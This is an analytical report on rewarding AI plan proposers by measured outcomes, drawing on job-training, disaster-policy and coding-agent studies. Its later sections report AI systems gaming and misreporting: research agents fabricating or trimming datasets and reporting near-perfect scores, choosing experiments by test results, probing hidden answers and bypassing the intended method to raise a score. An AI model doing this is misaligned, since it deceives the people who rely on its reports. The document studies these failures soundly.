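Several plans may also be running at once. If the city starts plan C and a vaccination drive on the same day and hospital admissions fall by 30, it can't tell from the total how much of the fall came from cleaner air. *Estimating worldwide effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence* deals with the same problem in pandemic restrictions. Estimates of each measure's effect become very imprecise when the measures overlap partly and impossible when they overlap completely. If the city's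 other plans account for 90 percent of the variation in where and when plan C runs, it needs ten times as much data to estimate plan C's effect equally precisely as it would if the plans were unrelated.

Splitting the credit equally creates new distortions. Suppose five plans split the credit for changes in admissions. The proposer of plan C gets a fifth of its 25 units, or 5, plus a fifth of whatever the other four achieve. If the other four achieve little, the proposer does better by proposing reminders, which earn the full 10. If they achieve 100 units together, the proposer gets 20 even for a useless plan.

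### Costs that nobody records

Suppose a proposer whose score depends on clinic costs suggests replacing ten receptionists with an automated phone line. Each resident then spends three more minutes a year on the phone. For a million residents, that is 50,000 hours, about as much as 25 people work in a year. The clinics' accounts record the ten salaries saved but not the lost time. Another plan might save six salaries without wasting anyone's time. It would be much better for the city but would score lower.

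A proposer scored on the accounts has a reason to favor plans that move costs out of them. If a clinic pays a cost, the score falls by that amount, but if a million people each lose a little time instead, the score stays the same. Residents are also unlikely to correct the error, because while a thousand patients who lost their clinic would probably protest, hardly anyone complains to the city about losing three minutes.

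An experiment in Bogotá shows how a local result can look better than the overall one. For *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, more municipal services, both or neither. The extra attention seemed to reduce crime modestly on the streets that received it, but crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to nearby streets. In a 2019 version of the study, Blattman and colleagues ruled out a reduction in total crime of more than 2 to 3 percent. A score based only on the treated streets would have included the drop in crime there but not any increase nearby.

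The 2019 version also reports a 5 percent fall in homicide and rape across the whole city. That would be very valuable, but the evidence for it was only suggestive, even with nearly two thousand streets in the study.

### Prevention, where success is a non-event

Prevention is hard to score because success means something did not happen. Suppose a flood barrier halves a city's yearly chance of a serious flood, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. In 199 years out of 200, the city's flood records would be the same with or without the barrier. By the standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions, confirming the reduction would take about 4,700 years of records from cities with such barriers and as many from cities without them. Repairs are much easier to record because the damage is visible and the city has a list of the people it helped.

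Voters seem to show a similar bias, rewarding governments for disaster relief more than for preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 US counties, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for the national result in each election. When relief spending over the three years before an election was $10 per person instead of $1, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

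Preparedness seemed an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $1.60 to $13. Further spending might prevent less damage per dollar, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Still, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

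The study gives little support to the obvious explanation that voters overlook preparedness because its benefits are delayed. Relief spending in the year before the election had about the same effect on votes as relief spending over three years, so voters weren't simply forgetting earlier spending. They also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, although this is weaker evidence because a finished barrier has no visible effect until the next flood. Stronger evidence is that voters gave no detectable extra credit for earlier preparedness in places where disasters had since caused more damage.

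Relief payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. This resembles the difference between plans A and C, because people notice help that comes to them personally. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would also reward prevention that helped individuals, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending was of that kind.

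Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 US adults, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also considered imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In 2023, when Covid was less prominent, a second survey of 2,104 people again found a strong preference for prevention. Voters also approved 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention, a slightly higher rate than for referendums in general.

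The surveys did not use random samples, and real voters rarely get a clear description of what a governor spent on prevention. This lack of information may explain why the two studies disagree. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters seldom hear about prevention spending, while relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. People who prefer prevention may therefore still reward relief. Publicizing prevention might help. A federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for highly visible prevention work, and the Democratic vote rose 1.9 percentage points more in their counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this.

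A city could have the same problem with its AI proposers. Even if the city values prevention highly, a score based on recorded improvements will rank repair work above a flood barrier.

### What better measurement can recover

A staggered rollout can provide the missing comparison group. If plan C limits traffic, the city can introduce the limits in a few districts at a time, in random order, and compare districts that have them with those still waiting. The public health researcher Ellicott Matthay recommends random staggering where possible. *Identifying opportunities for upstream evaluations relevant to child and maternal health* found many potentially important UK policies that researchers could not evaluate by comparing places with and without them, and it also recommends introducing policies in stages. It warns that this problem could lead to an "inverse evidence law", under which the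 most important policies have the weakest evidence.

The comparison ends when the last district joins, so a three-year rollout can't show what the plan does over ten years. Effects may also change during the rollout. *Choosing an analytic approach* notes that places that adopt a policy later may get better results because they have learned from the early ones. Cleaner air also drifts into districts that haven't joined yet, which makes the plan look less effective than it is. The city also needs enough districts, just as a comparison between cities needs enough cities.

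Pooling results from many similar plans makes up for weak evidence about each one. If a plan's effect is only 0.3 times the typical error in measuring it, the city would need results from about 87 independent plans of that kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. However, the pooled result is an average. It can show that clean-air plans are worth having, but not which proposer wrote the best one. If every proposer of a clean-air plan received the average reward, they would have a good reason to suggest clean air instead of reminders, but almost no reason to make their own plans better than the rest.

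Evaluating several plans together has a similar limitation. *Prevention Science and Health Equity* describes the Communities That Care study, which randomly assigned communities to receive either a set of family, school and community programs or none. The researchers could measure how the whole set affected drug use and delinquency among young people, but not how much each program contributed.

The city can also reduce the noise in its data. Halving the standard deviation cuts the required number of people to a quarter. Lewis and Rao had already removed some noise by adjusting for factors such as customers' past purchases, but most of their estimates were still too imprecise to be useful.

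None of these methods can detect a harm that nobody measures. A larger sample of clinic records still wouldn't show how much time residents spend on the phone, so the city would have to think of asking them. Pooling also doesn't help with a one-off plan, such as a flood barrier designed for a particular harbor. To reward that plan before the next major storm, the city would probably have to use an engineer's estimate of the damage the barrier will prevent.

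## How proposers can influence the measurement of their results

To score a plan, someone has to decide what to count, what to compare it with and when to stop counting. The plan itself often specifies some of these choices. A proposer rewarded for outcomes can therefore score higher by suggesting a plan that works better or one whose results will look better.

The mildest way for a proposer to influence the measurement of its results is to write a favorable metric, baseline, population or end date into the plan. It can also prefer plans whose results will be measured with a lenient instrument, and it can change when somebody records the results or what the people being measured report. The most extreme option is to alter the record itself, which is the only one of these that is plainly tampering.

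A proposer doesn't carry out plans, so it can influence the measurement of their results only through the text of the plan, which people read before they choose. Those readers should reject a plan that tells clinics to falsify their files. They are much less likely to reject one that compares its results with an unusually bad year, because any good plan also has to name a comparison year.

### Favorable terms in the plan

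Suppose the city's appointment reminders have no effect. Patients miss 10,000 appointments in year one, 9,800 in year two and 12,500 in year three, when a bus strike keeps people at home. In year four, the reminders start, the buses are running again, and patients miss 10,000 appointments.

| Baseline | Missed appointments | Apparent effect of the reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 10,000 | None |
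| Year two | 9,800 | 2% more missed |
| Year three | 12,500 | 20% fewer missed |
| Average of the three years | About 10,770 | 7% fewer missed |

If the city rewards any plan that cuts missed appointments by 10 percent, the reminders succeed only if year three is the baseline. Year three is easy to defend because it is the most recent year and many careful planners would use it. The proposer could choose it without knowing about the strike. If plans that start after a bad year and use it as the baseline keep scoring well in training, proposers will write more of them.

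Proposers can also influence their results through their choice of population. The best-studied example is a US job-training program for poor people, which Congress set up under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. More than 600 local centers ran the program, and the Department of Labor judged them largely by how many trainees had jobs when they left the program. Centers that beat their targets received extra money, which averaged 7 percent of a center's budget and reached 57 percent in one case. Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, point out that a trainee who arrived with a job and left with the same job counted as a success.

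The measure therefore favored people who were likely to have work anyway. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, cite an analysis of the program in Tennessee, which predicted that 61.6 percent of trainees would have been placed in jobs, instead of 70.7 percent, if participants had been a random sample of eligible people. Not all of that difference came from the centers' choices, since some eligible people never heard of the program or never applied.

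The department tried to correct for this by setting lower targets for centers that enrolled people with poorer prospects. In 1987, for example, each additional percentage point in the share of a center's trainees who received welfare lowered its employment target by about 0.28 points. But the centers had some control over whom they enrolled, so they could influence the target as well as the result. A center would do best by enrolling welfare recipients who were more employable than the formula predicted.

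Picking people with good prospects seems to have done little harm in this case. Heckman and colleagues found that the benefits of training did not vary much with people's prospects, so the choice of trainees made only a modest difference to the total benefit. At a center in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favored the applicants with the worst prospects, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest people. An AI proposer would resist the incentive in this way only if its training had given it a similar preference.

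Selection can do more damage in other settings. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) describe research on hospitals, where providers treated less severely ill patients after public report cards appeared. The researchers concluded that patients were worse off overall. In Chicago, schools that faced new consequences for poor test results placed more children in special education.

### Plans with lenient measurement

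A proposer can also pick plans whose results the existing measurements overstate, without changing the measurements themselves. Suppose a city can fund one of two programs to help people stop smoking. The first works for 60 percent of participants, and the city checks with a reliable blood test. The second works for 50 percent, and the city asks participants whether they have stopped. If 30 percent of those who still smoke say they have stopped, the city records a success rate of 65 percent for the second program and 60 percent for the first, even though the first works better.

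In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this kind of choice in two AI systems that design experiments, run them and write papers about the results. They created 20 sets of puzzles, ranging from easy to extremely hard, and asked each system to pick four to test its method on. The names of the sets gave no clue to their difficulty. In half of the runs, the researchers also listed a best score so far for each set, which they had made up so that easier sets had higher scores.

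One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, chose easy tests more often when it had the scores. The easiest group made up 18.0 percent of its choices without the scores and 47.1 percent with them. These figures cover only the research ideas that named a test, about a third of the total. The other system, Agent Laboratory, picked the first four sets on the list in about 80 percent of cases, with or without the scores.

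This is evidence that an AI system can drift toward easy tests without being told to, but not that it was trying to improve its results. The researchers stopped both systems at the planning stage, before they had any results to score. A high previous best score is also harder to beat, so an easy test isn't always the best choice for claiming progress. Luo and colleagues also found no evidence that either system chose between metrics to make its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which metric the instructions listed first.

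Both systems did worse when they could choose among experiments after seeing the results. Machine-learning researchers normally set aside some "test data" and use it only once, for the final evaluation. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst results in development had the best test score. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 selected that experiment 49 percent of the time, up from zero, and Agent Laboratory selected it 10 percent of the time, up from 1 percent.

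Choosing the metric after seeing the results is more dangerous because chance improvements can then be reported as success. If a plan has no effect, a standard significance test has a 2.5 percent chance of showing an improvement on any one metric. A proposer that could report the best of ten unrelated metrics would have a 22 percent chance of finding at least one that showed an improvement.

Pricing for customer-service AI raises the same problem of lenient measurement. A vendor that charges for each resolved case needs a rule for customers who stop replying, since some have their answer and others have given up. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 50 get what they need, 20 give up and 30 ask for a human. If the contract counts everyone who leaves without asking for a human as resolved, the vendor bills for 70 cases. If it counts only customers who confirm that the answer helped, and a fifth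 of those 50 do so, the vendor bills for 10.

The generous rule also rewards a system that hides the option of talking to a human, because some people who would have asked for one leave instead. The buyer could find some of these unresolved cases by checking whether customers come back with the same problem within a week, but this would miss customers who took their business elsewhere.

### Job-training centers that timed their results

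The job-training program is also the clearest example of people changing the time at which a result is recorded. Under an earlier program, centers could decide when a trainee had officially left. Some kept unsuccessful trainees enrolled for two or three years after their last contact, so the failures were never counted. The 1982 program therefore required centers to record an exit within 90 days of a trainee's last service.

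In *Making Government Accountable*, Courty and Marschke (2003) describe how centers used those 90 days. If a trainee had a job when training ended, the center usually recorded the exit at once, before the trainee could lose it. If not, the center waited and recorded the exit as soon as the trainee found work. Trainees who found no work usually stayed officially enrolled until day 90. If the centers had recorded each result on the last day of training, their recorded employment rates would have been 20 percent lower on average.

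This might be innocent, since a center could use the extra weeks to help people find jobs. But centers also timed exits around the end of the financial year, which is harder to explain that way. Suppose a center needs an employment rate of 64 percent, and 130 of the 200 trainees who have left so far had jobs, a rate of 65 percent. It also has 20 unemployed trainees whose exits it hasn't recorded. If it records them now, its rate falls to 59 percent and it misses the target, so it does better to wait until the next financial year. A center with a rate of 50 percent is already missing the target, so recording its unemployed trainees now does no harm and keeps them out of next year's rate. Courty and Marschke found that centers far above or far below their targets recorded the exits of unemployed trainees sooner than centers just above target.

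How much this matters depends on whether it changed anything besides the numbers. If every center inflated its rate by the same amount, the department could have subtracted that amount and lost nothing. Heckman and colleagues distinguish such manipulation from "gaming", which also wastes resources or works against the real goal. The timing of exits seems to have been gaming, since the centers that did it most had the smallest gains in earnings per trainee, perhaps because staff spent time tracking dates instead of helping people. Ineffective centers might also have had more reason to manipulate dates, which would produce the same pattern. But Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, also conclude that the behavior harmed the program's true goal.

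An AI proposer could build the same flexibility into a plan without mentioning dates. A plan for a city clinic might have staff close a case when the patient recovers or after 90 days without contact. This is a sensible way to run a clinic, but it also means that staff record each recovery at once and each failure only after a delay.

### Early results that did not predict later gains

The program was meant to raise earnings for years, so its early measures were useful only if they predicted lasting gains. Heckman and colleagues could test this because the government had run a large experiment at 16 centers. The centers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could receive training or to a control group that could not receive it for 18 months. The difference between the groups' later earnings shows how much the program helped.

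Nobody can observe what one person would have earned without training, so the researchers compared groups. They divided the men and women in the experiment into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and previous employment. For each group, they estimated the program's effect on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. They then checked whether the groups with the best early results, such as high wages at the end of training, had also gained the most from the program.

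Heckman and colleagues describe the correlation between short-term results and long-term effects as "essentially" zero, and many of the relationships they estimated were negative. In one comparison, hourly wages at the end of training explained only about 3 percent of the differences between groups in earnings gains over 18 months. The main exception was that groups of men with higher employment three months after leaving training also tended to have larger earnings gains, although the evidence for this was weak. The findings of five earlier studies of training programs ranged from similarly negative to mixed.

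The early measures could have failed even if every center had reported honestly. They recorded whether people had jobs, but not whether training had helped them get one. Good training can also lead people to continue their education, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

Because these centers were already earning rewards for their results, the experiment can't show whether the measure was always poor or manipulation had spoiled it. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose telling the two apart by comparing how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after an organization starts rewarding it. If the link weakens, people are probably gaming the measure. Data from a public organization fit this pattern. A city could run the same test by collecting a new metric for some time before rewarding it, but it would also need a trustworthy measure of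 the true goal.

### Changing what people report

In 1988 the Department of Labor began replacing the measures taken at exit with measures taken three months later. This made it harder to pick a convenient date and should have encouraged centers to offer training with longer-lasting benefits. Courty and Marschke asked administrators how they had responded. Nine of the eleven who answered said that their staff now kept track of trainees for the three months. Some centers paid for childcare, transportation or clothing during that time, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on. All the administrators said that after the third month the centers offered no more help finding work and did not contact the trainees again.

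Childcare may well have helped people keep their jobs, so some of this was the effect the department wanted. But the center timed the help to the measurement. If an employer had agreed to keep a trainee for three months and then let them go, the center would still have been credited with a success, even though the trainee would have gained very little.

A plan can also change how often people report problems, which can make its results look better or worse than they are. Suppose 1,000 residents a year have a problem with a city service, and 20 percent of them complain. A new plan raises the number of problems to 1,500 but moves complaints to an online form that requires an account, so only 10 percent complain. The city receives 150 complaints instead of 200, and the service appears to have improved by a quarter. Conversely, a good plan that makes complaining easier can lead to more complaints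 even if the service hasn't become worse.

The timing of a survey can have a similar effect. Shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues rated a misleading chatbot highly until they found out what they had bought. A plan with a survey at checkout would have looked excellent, and surveying customers then is ordinary practice.

### Altering the record

In the most extreme cases, someone changes the data. Heckman and colleagues describe how the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers who cheated on their students' tests. The economists searched for classes with both unexpected jumps in scores and suspicious patterns of answers, because either sign alone could have an innocent explanation.

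A proposer in an open agency should have no access to the records, so to change them it would need help from whoever carries out the plan. An AI system that does everything itself has more opportunity. In another experiment by Luo and colleagues, The AI Scientist v2 was supposed to test its methods on data that contained deliberate errors, which limited an honest score to 70 or 80 percent. In 5 of 20 runs, the system used only part of the data or made up its own, and in 4 of those it reported scores between 97 and 100 percent. The resulting papers did not always mention the change.

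The researchers think the system used small or invented datasets to get good results quickly, since such datasets are easier to work with. Agent Laboratory did the same thing, and the reason recorded in its log was faster testing. Using them would mislead a reader of the paper whatever the reason.

### Payment for claimed success

Some of these problems come from rewarding whoever reports the result. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* simulates an AI assistant that handles 3,000 tasks and reports whether each succeeded. In one version the assistant gets no bonus, and in another it gets a bonus worth half the task's value whenever it claims success, and nobody checks the claim.

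| | No bonus | Bonus for claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that really succeeded | 54.4% | 54.7% |
| Share of claims that were false | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Net value to the owner, after bonuses | 5,269 | −3,166 |

The owner paid a lot and got almost nothing for it, but this result follows largely from the simulation's assumptions. The simulated assistant can collect most of its bonus without doing the work, so it has little reason to work harder. The share of false claims is the same in both versions because the simulation bases the tendency to overclaim on how well somebody checks the task, not on the size of the bonus. The simulation therefore illustrates why paying for unchecked claims is a bad deal, but it doesn't show whether such payment makes real AI systems less honest.

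The same work includes 240 runs with two real language models. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded, so merely promising a bonus may do little. Training on a reward differs from promising one because it changes the model.

In the study by Højmark and colleagues, o3 sided more with its grader against the developer's leadership as training went on. The researchers told the model what the grader would reward, whereas a proposer would have to work this out. That may not be hard for a system that can read the city's published rules, its past scores and the plans that earned them. In the job-training program, local managers found ways around the measures because they knew the daily work better than the officials who designed the rules. An AI proposer could gain a similar advantage by learning a city's records better than the officials who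 keep them.

### Rules fixed before anyone sees a plan

The simplest defense is to take the choice of measurement away from the proposer. Before asking for plans, the city can decide which metric to use for each kind of plan, which years to use as a baseline and when to stop counting. In the bus strike example, a rule that always used the median of the last three years would have given a baseline of 10,000 and correctly shown no effect.

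A fixed rule can still give a wrong figure. If the strike had lasted for two of the three years, the median would have been too high as well. A metric chosen in advance may also suit some plans badly. If the city lets proposers ask for exceptions, they regain some of the choice that the rule removed.

Fixed rules also don't stop proposers from choosing plans that suit the measure. Once proposers know that the city will measure smoking by asking people, they can favor programs whose participants tend to exaggerate their success. The Department of Labor defined its main measures centrally, and the centers responded by changing whom they enrolled and when they recorded exits.

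### Measurement by a separate party

Someone with no stake in the result can do the measuring. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn that organizations often can't rely on the performance figures that vendors supply with automated decision systems. For example, outside researchers studied a widely used model from the company Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They found that it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. Even an honest vendor's figures can be unreliable, because a system often performs differently on new patients than on those its developers studied.

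An independent evaluation is expensive if the evaluator also has to find out what would have happened without the plan. The job-training experiment did this with a control group, and by one estimate it took seven years and cost over $21 million for only 16 centers. An evaluator who only collects the agreed figures costs less and will report them honestly, but that doesn't correct for a lenient definition.

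Several checks are better than one if they fail for different reasons. According to the formula in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, three independent checks that each catch half of all false claims together catch 87.5 percent. But if all three rely on the same clinic database, an error in it can make them all miss the same false claim, and the second and third checks may add nothing. Using copies of one AI model as separate evaluators could cause the same problem.

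Evaluators also need to see how a result came about. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor to find four kinds of flaw in automated research, including poor choices of test and selective reporting. When it saw only the finished paper, it was right 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance. With the system's logs and code, it was right 74 percent of the time. A city could similarly keep a proposer's drafts, which might show that the proposer had tried three baseline years before settling on one. But the drafts would reveal nothing if training had given the proposer a habit of using the worst year.

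Even the better-informed auditor wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound projects. Half of the projects in the experiment were flawed, but in practice the share may be much smaller. If 50 out of 1,000 plans had manipulated measurements, an equally accurate auditor would flag about 39 of them and 285 of the other 950, and someone would have to investigate all 324 to find the manipulated ones.

### Spot checks after the reward

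The city can also return later to see whether a success has lasted. But if proposers know the date of the check, they can work toward it, as the job-training centers did when their program changed to three-month measures. Heckman and colleagues also found that the measures taken at three months usually had a weaker relationship with long-term gains than those taken at exit.

An unpredictable evaluation date would be harder to prepare for. If an evaluator could check on a trainee at any time in the next three years, a center would gain little by persuading an employer to wait until week 13. The city would need the power to take back some of the reward, and effects that appeared after the third year would still be missed. To save money, the city could check only a random share of plans. Wang and colleagues' tests of audits on language models suggest making checks frequent and penalties mild.

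Checking every task can cost more than it saves. In another version of the simulation in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, the owner checked every task at a basic level and paid bonuses only for verified success. The share of tasks that actually succeeded rose to 63.2 percent and false claims fell to 14.8 percent, but the cost per task rose by more than 60 percent and the owner still lost money after paying bonuses. The owner did better financially than in the version without bonuses only when the system also adjusted the amount of checking and computing power for each task.

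Any of these defenses will probably need revision once proposers have adapted to it. Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in the job-training program in which officials set a measure, managers learned to game it, and officials replaced it. The program began in 1982, and officials did not finish phasing out the exit measures until the early 1990s. A proposer in continuous training could adapt to a new rule much faster than that. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report that paying contractors for results often raises measured performance but also distorts it, and that several governments have gone back to fixed payments or to running the services themselves.

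## Evidence from AI coding and research agents

Software is a good place to check whether AI agents neglect later results when people judge them on immediate ones. A developer can find out within minutes whether new code passes its tests, which are short programs that check its behavior, but it can take months to learn whether the code is easy to maintain. Programmers call the extra work that a shortcut creates later technical debt. Under the multitask model, agents rewarded for passing tests would create plenty of it.

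The evidence only partly fits that prediction. Coding agents often break earlier work or leave it unfinished. But when their code passes all its tests, they can build on it about as well as on human-written code. Research agents have made rapid progress toward a single score, but much less on questions without one.

### Coding agents that inherit their own work

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark called SWE-Maintain from the histories of 50 real software projects. It contains 100 sequences of three tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in the order the developers originally did them. Agents did the second and third tasks of each sequence twice, once starting from the human developers' solutions to the earlier tasks, as in most benchmarks, and once starting from their own.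 Everything else was the same, so the difference in success shows how much harder the later tasks are when an agent builds on its own work.

The researchers tested five coding systems, each with two language models, for a total of 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code (95 percent confidence interval, 4.1 to 7.2 points), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The average gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs began with identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later gaps.

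Those figures count a task as solved if the code passed that task's own tests. Under a stricter standard, which also required the code to pass all the tests from earlier tasks, the success rate was 33.6 percent with the developers' code and 19.6 percent with the agents' own. Even the best combination kept all three tasks working in only 24 percent of sequences.

The stricter gap came entirely from cases where the agent's earlier code already failed a test.

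| Agent's own starting code | Pairs of runs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Part of the difference in the top row follows from how the stricter standard is defined. An agent that starts with a failing test can't meet it without repairing the fault, which nobody had asked it to do. But in these cases the agents were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to solve the new task itself.

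One sequence of tasks shows how a fault can spread. An agent first had to add a function that reads a list of file changes from text. It split the text in a way that dropped the line endings, and its code failed the tests. The next task was to make another part of the program accept text. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty method and failed again.

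### Broken behavior and bad structure

When agents' own code passed every test, they did slightly better working with it than with other code, although the difference could be chance. The advantage was 2.7 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1, after Pan and colleagues left out tasks that an earlier change had already solved and a few they couldn't check. If AI-written code passed its tests but was so badly organized that it made every later change harder, as is commonly said, the agents should have done worse with their own code.

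Other results also count against bad structure as the main problem. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it typically used only about 3 percent more tokens with its own code than with the developers', so it wasn't struggling to understand what it had written. The researchers also measured six properties of each earlier change, including its size and complexity compared with the developers' version. None reliably predicted when an agent would fail with its own code but succeed with the developers'. There were only 36 such failures, though, so the analysis could have missed a weak relationship.

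It is less clear that the agents neglected earlier behavior, because many of the faults they inherited came from tasks they had failed. They solved about 43 percent of the first tasks on average, so more than half of the second tasks began with unfinished work. Those failures came from a lack of skill and would happen whatever the agents were rewarded for.

The runs that started from the developers' code give better evidence of neglect, because all the earlier tests passed at the start. Across the ten combinations, agents solved an average of about 46 percent of the new tasks, but only about 34 percent without breaking an earlier test, so roughly one in four of their solutions broke something that had worked before.

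The agents couldn't see the tests, so they may not have known they were breaking anything. In ordinary software projects, developers can run the old tests automatically after every change, and Pan and colleagues recommend doing so. This broadens the metric without lengthening the measurement window, since old tests give results as quickly as new ones. Stronger models would also fail fewer of the first tasks and leave fewer faults for later tasks, so the 14-point gap may shrink.

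Three tasks may be too few for bad structure to matter. Half of the developers' changes were no longer than 17 lines, and a confusing design might cause trouble only after dozens of changes. The results also don't rule out a small harm. Where the agents' code passed every earlier test, their success on the new task alone differed by −1.4 points (confidence interval −4.0 to 1.1).

One case does resemble the common story. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The human developer added definitions that covered the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task needed. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. But code added later relied on the developer's definitions, so 8 of 10 tests for an unrelated task failed with the agent's version. A reward based on the first two sets of tests would have scored the two solutions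 equally.

### Studies that count warnings

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for technical debt in the code itself by examining about 302,600 changes by AI coding assistants in 6,299 public software projects. Before and after each change, they ran programs that search code for suspicious patterns, and they found 484,366 new problems. About 89 percent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't stop it from working. Of the problems they could track, 22.7 percent were still there in the latest version of the project.

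The same changes removed slightly more code smells than they added, 439,817 against 432,748, which weakens their apparent support for the common story. But the assistants added more mistakes that can make a program fail than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. In one project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. The program crashed when it reached that line, and a maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

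The study has no comparison with human programmers, so it can't show whether 22.7 percent is unusually high. The number of surviving problems rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to over 100,000 by February 2026, but the use of AI assistants also grew rapidly. Problems more than nine months old were about as likely to have survived (22.8 percent) as those less than three months old (21.3 percent). This may mean that developers who don't fix a problem early tend not to fix it at all.

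Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to make the missing comparison between AI and human code. The paper is a registered report, which describes a study before there are any results, so its title is not a finding. The researchers will take problems that human developers solved before 2021, restore each project to its earlier state and have AI agents solve the same problems. They expect the agents' code to score worse on measures of maintainability and to build up debt faster from one release to the next. The agents' language models may have been trained on the human solutions, which could complicate the comparison by making the agents' code more like human code than it usually is.

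The researchers disagree about what counts as technical debt. Liu and colleagues count warnings, and Coppola and colleagues will rely on similar automatic measures. Pan and colleagues tested whether later work became harder, and found little sign that structural measures predict it. An unused variable can stay in a program for years without causing much trouble, so the number of surviving warnings probably overstates the harm. A developer who rewarded agents for producing fewer warnings would be using another quick metric whose link to the difficulty of later work is uncertain.

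But SWE-Maintain would miss a security hole that no test checks for. Agents also did all the later work in SWE-Maintain, and untidy code might slow down a human reader more than an AI. Both completed studies find more problems with what AI-written code does than with how it is organized, so their findings about the code differ less than their titles suggest.

### Research agents working toward one score

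The coding agents in these studies worked on tasks that someone else had chosen. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents also came up with the ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave them the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a capable AI model using only the judgements of a less capable one. People may face a larger version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

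The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's performance, S is the strong model's performance after training with the weak model's help, and C is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. For example, if W is 60 percent and C is 80 percent, a method that brings S to 65 percent has a PGR of 0.25.

Two researchers first spent seven days improving four existing methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings in a forum. They reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000. The result is remarkable, although the comparison isn't quite even because the people had far fewer hours and were adjusting methods from earlier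 papers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the researchers deliberately chose a problem with a single, objective measure of success, and that most problems in making AI safe are much less tidy. Each training run took less than two hours, so results also came quickly. Wen and colleagues argue that giving easily measured problems to agents would free people to work on vaguer ones. This argument is sensible, but it also shows that the pull toward measurable work can arise without a biased proposer. If agents make progress on measurable problems much cheaper, a research organization has a reason to spend more of its money on them.

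Agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers had tried to prevent this, but none of them predicted the methods the agents used:

- On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the weak model.
- On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, although they were supposed to find a way to learn from the weak model's judgements.
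- Agents could work out a hidden correct answer by changing one of their answers and checking whether the score rose. They did this for the five answers they were least sure of.
- Some agents trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

Limiting how often agents could check their score helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten checks in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents planned their checks more carefully but took the same shortcuts. Some of the shortcuts also worked on test data chosen to differ from the training data, so testing on such data, a common safeguard, would not have exposed them.

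Anthropic says the researchers disqualified the entries that gamed the score. They had also used the chatbot data for the main experiment because it was harder to game. But the agents could still check their scores on the final test as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high an estimate of how well the method works on new data.

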